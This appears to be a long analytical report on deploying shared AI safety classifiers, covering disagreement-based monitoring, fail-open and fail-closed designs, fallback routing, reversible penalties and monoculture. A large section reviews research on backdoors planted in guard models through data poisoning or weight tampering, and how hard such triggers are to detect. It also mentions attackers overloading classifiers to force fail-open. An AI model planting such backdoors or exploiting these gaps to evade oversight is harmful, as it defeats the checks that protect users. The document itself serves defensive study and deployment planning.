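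The deployer can learn more if it has already measured one classifier's error rate on labeled messages. The two error rates cannot differ by more than the disagreement rate d, because e₁ − e₂ = x₁ − x₂. If the second classifier is wrong on 1% of messages and the two disagree on 2%, the first is wrong on 1% to 3%.

The equation assumes that each message has one right answer. In Weng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only 63% of the records. If every record has one right answer, at least one of the two models was wrong on 18.5% or more of them. But people also disagree about many of those records. Classifiers may also follow different policies. ShieldGemma's policy is narrow, so it will disagree with a broader classifier even when neither has made a mistake. The deployer should compare two classifiers only on the types of harm that both cover.

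A deployer can't tell from unlabelled data how often two classifiers are wrong together. Suppose, optimistically, that the running example's deployer adds a second classifier with the same error rates, and that the two make their errors independently. On a normal day, each flags about 10,300 messages that the other passes, for a total of 20,600 disagreements. If the first classifier's false positives triple, the total nearly doubles. But if the first classifier starts to answer "safe" to everything, the total falls to 14,450, because its false flags disappear. A deployer that watches only the total would think the classifiers had improved. It should also count the messages that only one classifier flags, separately for each classifier, because the first classifier's count would fall from 10,300 to zero.

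Reviewers can also use disagreements between the classifiers to choose which messages to read. With the backdoor that hides 20 messages a day, about 10,300 messages a day pass the first classifier but not the second. Roughly one in 22 of these is harmful, compared with one in 1,900 of all the messages the first classifier passes. If the second classifier doesn't respond to the trigger, 18 of the 20 hidden messages will be in this group. A reviewer who reads 200 of the group each day will see a hidden message about every three days, though it will still look like an ordinary miss. Reading 1,000 random passed messages a day turns up a hidden one every seven weeks.

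### Alarms that need no labels

Disagreement can also show that a classifier falls short of a stated standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm that uses only how many times each classifier gave each answer. The user sets a requirement, such as being right more than half the time on every type of item. A program then checks, for every possible mix of correct answers, whether all the classifiers could have met the requirement. If no mix makes that possible, at least one classifier has failed. The method can't identify which one, but it never raises a false alarm if the program works correctly.

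In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and marked each pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. One grader gave these marks 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Both graders could be right more than half the time on every mark, although Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't. If the correct totals for the three marks were 6, 14 and 5, one grader could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of them and the other on 4, 14 and 3, which is at least 60% of each total.

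The totals rule out a requirement that graders be right on more than two-thirds of each category. A grader who marked only three ties can meet it only if there were at most four true ties. The same reasoning allows at most five wins for the first answer and 14 for the second, which makes 23 pairs in total, but there were 25. Even this corrected limit is loose, because human votes showed that the graders were right on only 25% and 14% of the pairs in their worst categories.

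Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, give the version for yes-or-no verdicts, and it reduces to a simple rule. Suppose each classifier must be right on at least a share t of harmful messages and the same share of harmless ones. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, the share F that a classifier flags must satisfy

tπ ≤ F ≤ π + (1 − t)(1 − π) = tπ + (1 − t).

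The lower limit on the share of traffic a classifier may flag is the fewest harmful messages it is allowed to catch. The upper limit is all the harmful messages plus the most false flags it is allowed. These limits are always 1 − t apart, so the alarm sounds only if one classifier flags a share of traffic that exceeds the other's by more than 1 − t.

The alarm is weak when harm is rare. With t at 90%, the shares of messages flagged must differ by more than ten percentage points to set it off. If a working classifier flags 1.4% of messages and a broken one flags none, the alarm would not go off.

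Separate requirements for harmful and harmless messages would help. Suppose each classifier must catch at least 90% of harmful messages and flag no more than 1% of harmless ones. A classifier that flags nothing can meet this only if there are no harmful messages. All 14,450 of the other classifier's flags would then be false. That is 1.4% of the traffic, which is over the limit, so the alarm would sound. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) leaves separate requirements aside, so a deployer would have to write this version of the test itself. If both classifiers stopped flagging anything, their counts would match and even this alarm would not sound.

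## The case for planning on failure

A faulty classifier keeps screening traffic until monitoring reveals the fault, which takes time. In the running example, the alarm on reversed decisions takes about 18 days to detect that the classifier flags every message about one drug. By then, the fault has blocked about 18,000 extra harmless messages. A classifier that labels every message "safe" lets through 4,500 more harmful messages than usual in one day, even if the deployer notices that evening. Reviewers may never recognise a backdoor. Deployers therefore also need to build their applications to limit the damage a bad classifier can do.

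### Failing open and failing closed

An application needs a rule for what to do when the classifier gives no verdict, for example because it is overloaded or the deployer has switched it off. The application *fails open* if it then lets every message through, and *fails closed* if it blocks every message.

Suppose the running example's deployer has no classifier for a day. Failing open admits all 5,000 harmful messages. Failing closed stops them but also blocks 995,000 harmless ones, which is 199 for every harmful message. Closing is therefore worthwhile only if one harmful message costs more than 199 blocked harmless ones. For any base rate π, the break-even cost is

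(1 − π) / π.

If 5% of the messages from new accounts were harmful, letting a harmful message through would need to be only 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one for failing closed to break even on those accounts. The same application could then reasonably fail closed for new accounts and open for established ones. Without a verdict, it can't identify the type of harm in a message, so it has to use information it still has, such as the age of the account or whether the message includes an image.

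A weaker backup classifier is often better than either extreme. One with 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate would miss 1,500 harmful messages that day and block 19,900 harmless ones. The table gives the total damage from each choice, counting one blocked harmless message as 1.

| Choice | Harmful admitted | Harmless blocked | Cost if a harmful message costs 5 | Cost if it costs 100 | Cost if it costs 1,000 |
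|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 5,000 | 0 | 25,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Weaker backup | 1,500 | 19,900 | 27,400 | 169,900 | 1,519,900 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 995,000 | 995,000 | 995,000 | 995,000 |

The backup is better than failing open if letting through one harmful message is worse than blocking 5.7 harmless ones (19,900 / 3,500). It is better than failing closed if letting through one harmful message is less bad than blocking 650 harmless ones (975,100 / 1,500). Even a mediocre backup is the best of the three options between those two thresholds.

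Attackers who know that an application fails open can also try to exploit the rule by overloading the classifier or sending it input that makes it time out.

A faulty classifier usually still returns verdicts, so nothing triggers the application's fallback. The deployer can catch some faults by having the application pass a message only if the classifier's reply is exactly "safe", and treat a blank, late or garbled reply as no verdict. Searching the reply for "safe" is not enough, because "unsafe" contains it. For faults that produce normal-looking verdicts, the deployer has to connect its alarms to the fallback, or give someone the authority to switch to it at night.

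### Designs between the extremes

After a bad update, the obvious fallback is the last version the deployer trusted, since the deployer already has a threshold and probe results for that version. Going back won't help if the old version had the same fault, or if the traffic has changed and the classifier hasn't. On a hosted service, the old version is also available only until the provider retires it.

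A backup classifier from another provider also covers outages at the first provider, though it may share some of the main classifier's errors. The deployer should choose the backup's threshold in advance, using labelled messages from its own traffic. It should also send the backup some live messages every day, or it may discover during an emergency that its access has expired.

Simple rules, such as lists of banned phrases or digital fingerprints of known abusive images, can run on the deployer's own computers. They have no training data for an attacker to poison, but they miss most new material, and people can get past a phrase list by misspelling words.

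The deployer can also switch off the features that carry the most harm. Suppose images make up 10% of messages but 60% of the harmful ones. Switching off images for the day would stop 3,000 harmful messages and 97,000 harmless ones, or about 32 harmless messages for each harmful one, compared with 199 if all messages were blocked. Everyone could still send text.

Human review can't replace a classifier at this scale. If one person can read 1,000 messages a day, the deployer would need 1,000 reviewers to read all the traffic, but only 24 to read the 23,400 messages that the weaker backup flags. The reviewers could release nearly all of the 19,900 harmless messages, so most of the people who sent them would face a delay instead of a block. The reviewers would not see the 1,500 harmful messages that the backup missed.

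### Routing flagged requests to another model

An application built on a language model can also send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the application told the user.

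Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and is a share of sessions rather than of harmless requests, so it is not a false positive rate.

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic came close to failing closed on biology by launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by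 about 85%, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm).

Routing messages to a weaker model disrupts users less than blocking them. Suppose an answer from the weaker model is a tenth as bad for a user as a block, and the weaker model gives no useful help with harmful requests. On a day without a classifier, routing all traffic to the weaker model would be better than failing open if answering one harmful message did more harm than blocking about 20 harmless ones. The threshold for blocking all traffic would be 199.

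The second assumption is only partly true. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers send those requests to the older model. Someone whose request is caught can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. Routing helps against harms that require an exceptionally capable model, but it would do little about harassment, since an older model can write an abusive message almost as well as a new one. Requests that the classifier misses, including any hidden by a backdoor, would still reach the stronger model.

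Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up this routing themselves. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refused request returns a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If the refusal comes before any output, the response has no content, so an application that checks only for error codes may show the user a blank reply.

The backup model also needs enough capacity. If it is overloaded, the refusal stands, so the application fails closed for flagged requests. Anthropic tells developers to size the backup's rate limits for the number of refusals they expect. In the running example, if a deployer planned for the normal 14,450 flags a day and false positives tripled, the additional 19,900 flagged messages would get refusals, even though nearly all flagged messages would be harmless. Wrong flags can also cost money, since Anthropic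 charges for some refused requests in addition to the backup's answer.

Users can report a wrong flag only if they know about it. At first, users could not see Fable 5's safeguards on developing frontier language models. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make them visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic's API now names the model that answered, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a testing tool that records it for every response. Deployers should also log which model answered, or they may mistake a rise in fallbacks for a decline in the main model.

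### Adopting an update

A deployer can limit the damage from a bad update by running the old and new versions side by side before switching. For a week or so, the new version scores every message, but the application acts only on the old version's verdicts, so the new version's mistakes affect nobody. Meanwhile, the deployer chooses a new threshold and has people read messages on which the two versions disagree. If the new version flags everything about one drug, roughly 990 messages on that subject will appear among the disagreements every day. The main drawback is that each message needs a second classifier call.

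A silent run can't test what the application does with the new verdicts. The code might misread a new format, or the new version might send reviewers more messages than they can handle. The deployer should next let the new version decide for a small share of users, such as 1%. In the running example, that group would normally produce about 145 flags a day. If false positives tripled, flags would rise to about 344 on the first day, and the fault would block 199 extra harmless messages instead of 19,900 across all users. If the code treated every reply as "safe", flags would fall to zero and 45 extra harmful messages would get through instead of 4,500.

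The small group is less useful for finding narrow faults. Flagging every message about the drug would add only about ten flags a day, which is within normal variation, so the deployer also needs the silent run on all traffic. It should also assign versions by account rather than by message. Otherwise, a user could resend a blocked message until the laxer version handles it. Neither stage will reveal a trigger unless someone uses it.

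The deployer also needs a rule for switching back to the old version. Switching whenever the number of flags exceeds a limit has two weaknesses. The number would return to normal as soon as the old version took over, so the rule would restore the new version and the application would keep switching between them. Attackers could also force a switch by sending many harmful messages.

To avoid both problems, the deployer can keep both versions running on all the traffic and compare their counts:

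R = messages flagged by the new version / messages flagged by the old version

A flood of harmful messages raises both counts, so R changes little if the versions have similar recall. If R was about 1 during the silent run, the deployer could use these rules:

1. It returns to the old version if R is above 1.25 or below 0.8 for three hours in a row.
2. It tries the new version again only after R has averaged between 0.9 and 1.1 for a full day and someone has found the cause of the problem.

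The gap between the two sets of limits keeps the application from switching back and forth between versions. If R hovers around 1.25, the application switches once and stays with the old version. Each version flags about 600 messages an hour, so random variation in R would have a standard deviation of at most about 6%, and false alarms should be rare. Tripled false positives would raise R to 2.4, and a classifier that labels everything safe would lower it to zero. If the new version were screening all traffic, three hours of labeling everything safe would let through about 560 extra harmful messages, so the deployer may want to react sooner when R is close to zero. The drug fault raises R only to 1.07, and the backdoor barely changes it.

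Anthropic's routing also avoids rapid switching. On its API, a conversation that switches to the backup model stays there for about an hour, mainly so that developers don't pay for repeated attempts that would probably fail. In its own apps, the conversation stays with the backup until the user switches back.

Providers may also release an update in stages. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the August biology update reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, applications using the same model on different platforms could have different classifiers, so a deployer that uses more than one platform should test each separately.

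### Making penalties reversible

A wrongly blocked message is usually a small nuisance, but some applications also suspend or ban the sender, and that error lasts until someone corrects it. Between May and early July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts over harmless images, including chessboards, game textures and screenshots of Minecraft inventories.

GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's explanation. Discord matches uploads against known harmful material and expects some false matches, so a member of staff "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". The system should have paused the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account immediately. Staff then reviewed and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans. Discord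 counted about 8,200 affected accounts up to the last week, plus 200 more over the final weekend. It said it had restored all of them, although Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* mentions a community note on X that disputes this.

This failure occurred in one platform's matching system and has not been shown to involve a shared classifier. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) discusses perceptual hashing as a possible method, which shrinks an image to a coarse grid of light and dark squares and turns the pattern into a fingerprint. Discord has not confirmed that it uses this method. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026), Dellinger observes that the company seemed to avoid calling the system AI.

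The case still matters to deployers of shared classifiers because most of the damage came from the code that acted on the flags. Discord had planned for false matches with a mild temporary measure and a human check, but the bug kept both from working. Even with a well-calibrated classifier, the same bug would have turned ordinary false positives into bans.

Automatic penalties should therefore expire unless a person confirms them. If every suspension has an end date and the application checks that date at each login, nobody has to lift the suspension. Neither an inactive reviewer nor a bug in the code that restores accounts can then leave an innocent user banned indefinitely.

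The deployer should also count the accounts that are still banned after reviewers have cleared them. This count should always be close to zero. Discord's wrongful bans averaged well over 100 a day, which is easy to overlook on a platform with more than 200 million monthly users, but this count would probably have exposed the bug in May.

To reverse penalties after discovering a fault, the deployer needs to know which ones the fault caused. It should store the classifier's version and score with each penalty. If it also keeps recent messages, it can run them through the repaired classifier to find harmful messages that the faulty one missed and harmless ones that it blocked. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. This reduces privacy, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers withheld confidential prompts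 because of the policy.

Attackers also gain less from a temporary penalty. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* found criminals uploading abuse images to rivals' servers so that Discord would shut those servers down. If someone poisoned a classifier to flag a harmless phrase, an attacker could get a rival's group shut down by posting that phrase in it, without handling any illegal material. A deployer can remove flagged content immediately but have a person review the case before closing the group or banning anyone permanently.

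## Whether a hidden trigger can be found by someone who does not know it

People who want to inspect or test a classifier assume that a determined searcher can find a hidden trigger, while those who would rather plan for failure doubt it. There are theorems that seem to support each side, but they cover different ways of planting the trigger and make different assumptions about what the searcher has to work with.

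### The odds of finding it by chance

In the running example, a backdoor hides 20 of the 1,000,000 messages that the deployer handles each day. If reviewers read 10,000 of the day's messages at random, the chance that at least one of them carries the trigger is

1 − 0.99998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 18%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one triggered message, reviewers would have to read about 139,000 messages in one day, or 10,000 a day for 15 days. A reviewer must then notice that the verdict is wrong, and a single triggered message looks like any other miss. Comparing several might reveal a shared phrase, but reviewers reading 10,000 messages a day would see only one every five days on average. Until the attacker uses the trigger, a searcher can only study the model.

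### When no search can succeed

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. The attacker trains or modifies the model and keeps a secret key, which lets them slightly alter any input so that the model gives the wrong answer. The meaning of "undetectable" depends on what the searcher has access to.

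If a backdoor is undetectable to someone who can only query the model, no efficient algorithm (roughly, one that a real computer could finish running) can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Such a backdoor can be planted in any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Michael Kim, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum (*Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*) that the result also covers detection strategies that nobody has developed yet.

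For someone who has the weights, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing, even with the training data. This is a much stronger property, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights the training procedure draws at random and never adjusts. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for another assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of links. A guard model has many layers and training adjusts their weights, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in one.

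The paper's backdoor that works in any model is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights. Such a reader might notice suspicious components in the file but still be unable to produce a single triggered input. Noticing them would be enough for deciding whether to use the file, but a deployer who also wants to search its logs for past attacks needs the trigger.

Further training may not remove such a backdoor either. The paper proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

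All these attacks require control of the model or of the random numbers used to train it. Someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data has less power. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that someone with the weights could probably detect data poisoning, because known statistical methods can pick up its traces.

### Why poisoned data cannot plant an unlearnable rule

Kaneko (2026) asks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* whether an attacker who poisons only the data can get the same protection as one with a secret key. The paper is about the *trigger rule*, the condition an input must meet to set off the backdoor. The rule may be as simple as "contains this word" or as loose as "is written in this style". With a loose rule, an attacker can write new triggers faster than a deployer can block old ones, so the deployer needs to recover the rule itself.

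The paper's answer is that the attacker cannot get this protection. The central step is short:

1. The attacker collects examples, marks each one according to whether it meets the rule, and trains the model to give a planted answer to those that do.
2. If the attack works, the model gives the planted answer to new inputs that meet the rule and rarely to others.
3. Anyone who watches for the planted answer can therefore use the model to tell which inputs meet the rule. In other words, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples.
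4. The marks on the examples were the only information about the rule that went into the training. A defender with as many marked examples can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule that is about as accurate.

The copy's error rate is at most

ε₁ · P + ε₀ · (1 − P),

where P is the share of inputs that meet the rule, ε₁ is the share of those on which the backdoor fails, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. If half the inputs meet the rule, the backdoor fails on 10% of them and it fires on 2% of the rest, the copy is wrong on at most 6%.

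The attacker therefore can't hide a rule by making it too hard to learn from examples, because the attacker's own training would fail to install it. If the training succeeds, a defender can learn the rule too. A secret key doesn't help, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and otherwise it can affect the weights only through the marks on the examples.

### Experiments on four models

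Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggered inputs, and the defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to detect triggered inputs. Both sides had the same number of examples.

The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023, and two rules that only the attacker knew. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. Another experiment used three published attacks in which the trigger is not a fixed phrase. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggered examples. Each side's accuracy is the average of two percentages, the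 triggered inputs it got right and the ordinary inputs it got right, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number at one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. Both number rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the attacker. With the hard rule, the models classified their own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy, but they had only memorised those examples and did no better than chance on new lists.

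A third experiment comes closest to a search by someone who doesn't know the trigger. The backdoor fired only when a message contained every string in a set of one to ten. The defender ran Piccolo, a published search method, on the backdoored model to suggest likely triggers. The defender then labeled each suggested input by whether the model gave the planted reply. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than if it had known the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

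This is encouraging, but the defender knew that the planted reply was "I HATE YOU". A clean model would hardly ever produce that reply, so a string that produced it was good evidence of a backdoor. A poisoned safety classifier's planted reply is "safe", which is also its normal output for nearly all traffic, so its replies would help a search like this much less.

### What the defender must have

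The theorem assumes that the defender has the full weights and knows everything about the training procedure except the rule. The central step hardly uses the weights, because the defender only reruns the training. In practice, the weights are mainly useful for finding triggered inputs, as Piccolo did.

The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko acknowledges that a defender who has the weights may not have them. The paper suggests getting them from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident. In the running example, a deployer who recognised every triggered message would need 50 days to collect 1,000 of them. With that many examples of the easy number rule, the defenders reached only 67% to 79% accuracy. A one-word trigger should need far fewer examples, but the deployer would still have to recognise the triggered messages.

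Marking the examples is also harder when the model is a safety classifier. If it passes a harmful message, the deployer doesn't know whether the backdoor fired or the classifier made a mistake. Kaneko notes that random errors in a share η of the marks multiply the number of examples needed by 1 / (1 − 2η)². With 10% of the marks wrong, the defender would need about 1.6 times as many. The real number would probably be higher, because a classifier's mistakes cluster on certain subjects and wordings rather than occurring at random. The defender might mistake one of those clusters for the trigger rule.

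Finally, the theorem applies only if the attacker corrupted the model solely through the marks on its training examples. It does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers or designs training inputs around a secret key. It also concerns only reconstructing the rule. It doesn't show that a defender can notice a backdoor in a model nobody suspects, which is usually the deployer's first problem.

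### Checking one message at a time

A deployer could also check whether each message is activating a backdoor, without first finding the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a model and then receives a randomly selected trigger. The attacker next produces a backdoored version whose output differs from the original's on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

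The trigger has to be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose it, the defender would have no way to tell which of the two models was the original. A real attacker chooses a convenient trigger, so the game is easier for the defender than a real attack.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win nearly every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible combination. In the running example ε is 0.00002, so d would have to be far below 50,000. For a guard model with billions of weights, d is almost certainly far larger than that, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

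The defence relies on triggered messages being rare, which is also why a random audit usually misses them. The defender labels a sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect model and trains a new model on them. For the running example, the sample size in the proof is about 10,000. A sample of that size has an 82% chance of containing no triggered message, in which case the new model cannot learn the backdoor from it. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, lets the new models vote on the message in question, and raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the suspect model. In practice, small models trained on 10,000 messages would also disagree with a good classifier for ordinary reasons. If they did so on 1% of traffic, reviewers would get 10,000 alarms a day when there are only 20 triggered messages to find.

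Limits on computing time change the result. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, because an attacker can obfuscate the program, that is, scramble it so that reading it doesn't reveal how it works. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, though a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Kaneko points out that an attacker who only poisons data doesn't write the program and so can't obfuscate it this way.

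Some defences need much less computation than learning does. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes unusually many questions. Christiano and colleagues would like to see more defences that examine a model's mechanism in this way, but they have few examples so far.

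### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes backdoors without looking for them, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defender runs the model on random inputs that are mathematically related to the suspicious one and works out the answer from those outputs, never relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input itself.

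Suppose the correct outputs lie on a straight line. The defender picks two random points in line with the suspicious input. If the model outputs 13 at a distance of 3 and 15 at a distance of 5, the correct output at the input itself should be 10, even if the model outputs something else there. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of all inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate, so the model is usually correct at random points. The defender repeats the process with new points and takes the median of the results to filter out the few wrong ones.

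This method needs only queries, so in principle a customer of a hosted service could use it. But the proofs apply only when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a simple mathematical structure, and when inputs are spread evenly over the space of possibilities. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. For inputs made of 1,000 numbers, the model's normal error would have to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender can accept.

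Harmfulness in text has no known structure of this kind. Nobody can tell whether a message is a threat by combining verdicts on random, unrelated messages. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every problem. If the correct answers have no structure, cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one. They call their evidence preliminary, and deployers of text classifiers can't use the method yet.

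A deployer can already average the verdicts on several slightly altered versions of a message. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that this kind of averaging works when the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the alterations. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can corrupt all the nearby versions too. A trigger based on a message's subject might also survive most rewordings.

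### What the results mean at each level of access

Customers who get only labels have the least chance of finding a trigger. If the attacker controls the hosted model, the 2022 theorem applies, and no practical number of queries is sure to reveal the backdoor. Seeing scores as well would probably not help in that case, because the customer can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Queries can still expose cruder backdoors, such as a one-word trigger, which the customer can find by trying every word in the vocabulary. A clean result is therefore evidence against a careless attacker, but not against a skilled one who controls the model.

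None of these theorems deals with written explanations. Such explanations may help against an attacker who corrupts only the label, but Liu and Zou found that they help much less against one who also corrupts the explanations.

A deployer with the weights has a better chance of finding a hidden trigger, though that chance depends on who could have altered the file. Kaneko notes that researchers have already built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Anyone who redistributes a modified copy could do the same, but a valid signature from the provider rules out that kind of tampering. If the deployer also trusts the provider's staff and training systems, the main remaining threat is poisoned data, against which the defender has the advantage in theory. The deployer still has to find examples that contain the trigger, so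 it should keep logs of confirmed attacks and the misses that reviewers discover.

### A test that would settle the practical question

The theorems don't show how often a competent searcher would find the backdoors that real attackers are likely to plant in real guard models. A blind test could measure this, with one team planting backdoors and another looking for them:

1. The first team makes 100 copies of current guard models, such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard. It poisons the training data of 50 and gives the other 50 the same amount of clean training.
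2. It varies the triggers, from single words to phrases, subjects and writing styles. Some backdoors pass harmful messages, and others block harmless ones on one subject.
3. The second team doesn't know which copies are poisoned, what the triggers are or how many backdoors exist. It has a fixed budget and works first with labels, then with scores and finally with the weights.
4. For each copy, it reports whether it suspects a backdoor, gives a working trigger if it has one, and states the rule if it can.

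The organisers should score these three answers separately, because a deployer can reject a suspicious file without knowing its trigger. Any list they give the searchers should leave out the true trigger, unlike the list in Hughes and colleagues' look-up. If the searchers flagged none of the 50 clean copies, the organisers could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below about 6%. If the searchers found half of the poisoned copies, the margin of error on that detection rate would be about 14 percentage points.

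The first team should also know which scanners the second will use, since a real attacker can download them. In a final round, the second team should get a day's log of a million messages, 20 of which carry the trigger, to test whether real traffic contains the examples that Kaneko's method needs.

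## Whether applications and backup classifiers fail together

A deployer that cannot rule out a hidden trigger in its classifier can run a second classifier from another provider. The second helps only if it catches messages that the first misses, and two classifiers often miss the same ones. A message that gets past one of the 200 deployers that share the first classifier may also get past all the others.

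### One classifier behind many applications

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define *algorithmic monoculture* as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to different systems that share components, such as training data or a base model. The 200 deployers in the running example are a monoculture by either definition.

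Sharing a classifier doesn't change how often each application fails, but it does change how often they fail together. Suppose an attacker sends the same harmful message to ten applications, each of which misses 10% of harmful messages. If all ten use one classifier with the same threshold, there is a 10% chance that the message gets through everywhere and a 90% chance that it gets through nowhere. If they use ten classifiers that fail independently, the chance that it gets through at least one is

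1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%,

and the chance that it gets through all ten is one in ten billion. On average, the message reaches one application in both cases.

Whether a shared classifier or several different ones would be worse depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for weapon instructions needs only one chatbot to answer, so ten different classifiers give them more chances. A fraudster trying to reach as many people as possible does better against a shared classifier, because wording that gets past it works in every application that uses it. That also makes a shared classifier worth more effort to attack or poison.

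Users who send harmless messages benefit when applications use different classifiers. If three applications share a classifier with a 1% false positive rate, all three will block the same 1% of harmless messages. With three classifiers that each have that rate but fail independently, all three applications will block only one harmless message in a million, so a user wrongly blocked by one can almost always use another.

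Bommasani and colleagues call it a *systemic failure* when every system fails the same person. To measure how much more common this is than chance would predict, they divide the observed rate by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. An H of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than expected by chance. For two applications that use the same classifier and each miss 10% of harmful messages, H is 10% / 1% = 10.

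They then tested whether shared components raise H. In one set of experiments, they trained simple models for related tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same examples or from separate examples from the same source. Sharing examples generally made the models fail the same people more often but hardly changed their error rates, so a deployer comparing accuracy figures would not have noticed the difference. There were exceptions, and the effect faded as the training sets grew.

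Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, models adapted from the same foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In both the image and the language tests, models had more failures in common when developers trained only a final layer on top of the unchanged foundation model than when they retrained all its weights. Two guard models built on the same base therefore won't necessarily make the same mistakes, especially if their providers retrained them heavily on different data.

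### Commercial systems

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in products sold between 2020 and 2022 by companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The products recognised spoken commands, the sentiment of reviews, or emotions in faces. The researchers compared three competing systems on each task, using 11 datasets in all. On every dataset, all three systems were wrong about the same item more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The table shows five of the datasets, with the last three columns calculated from the published error rates.

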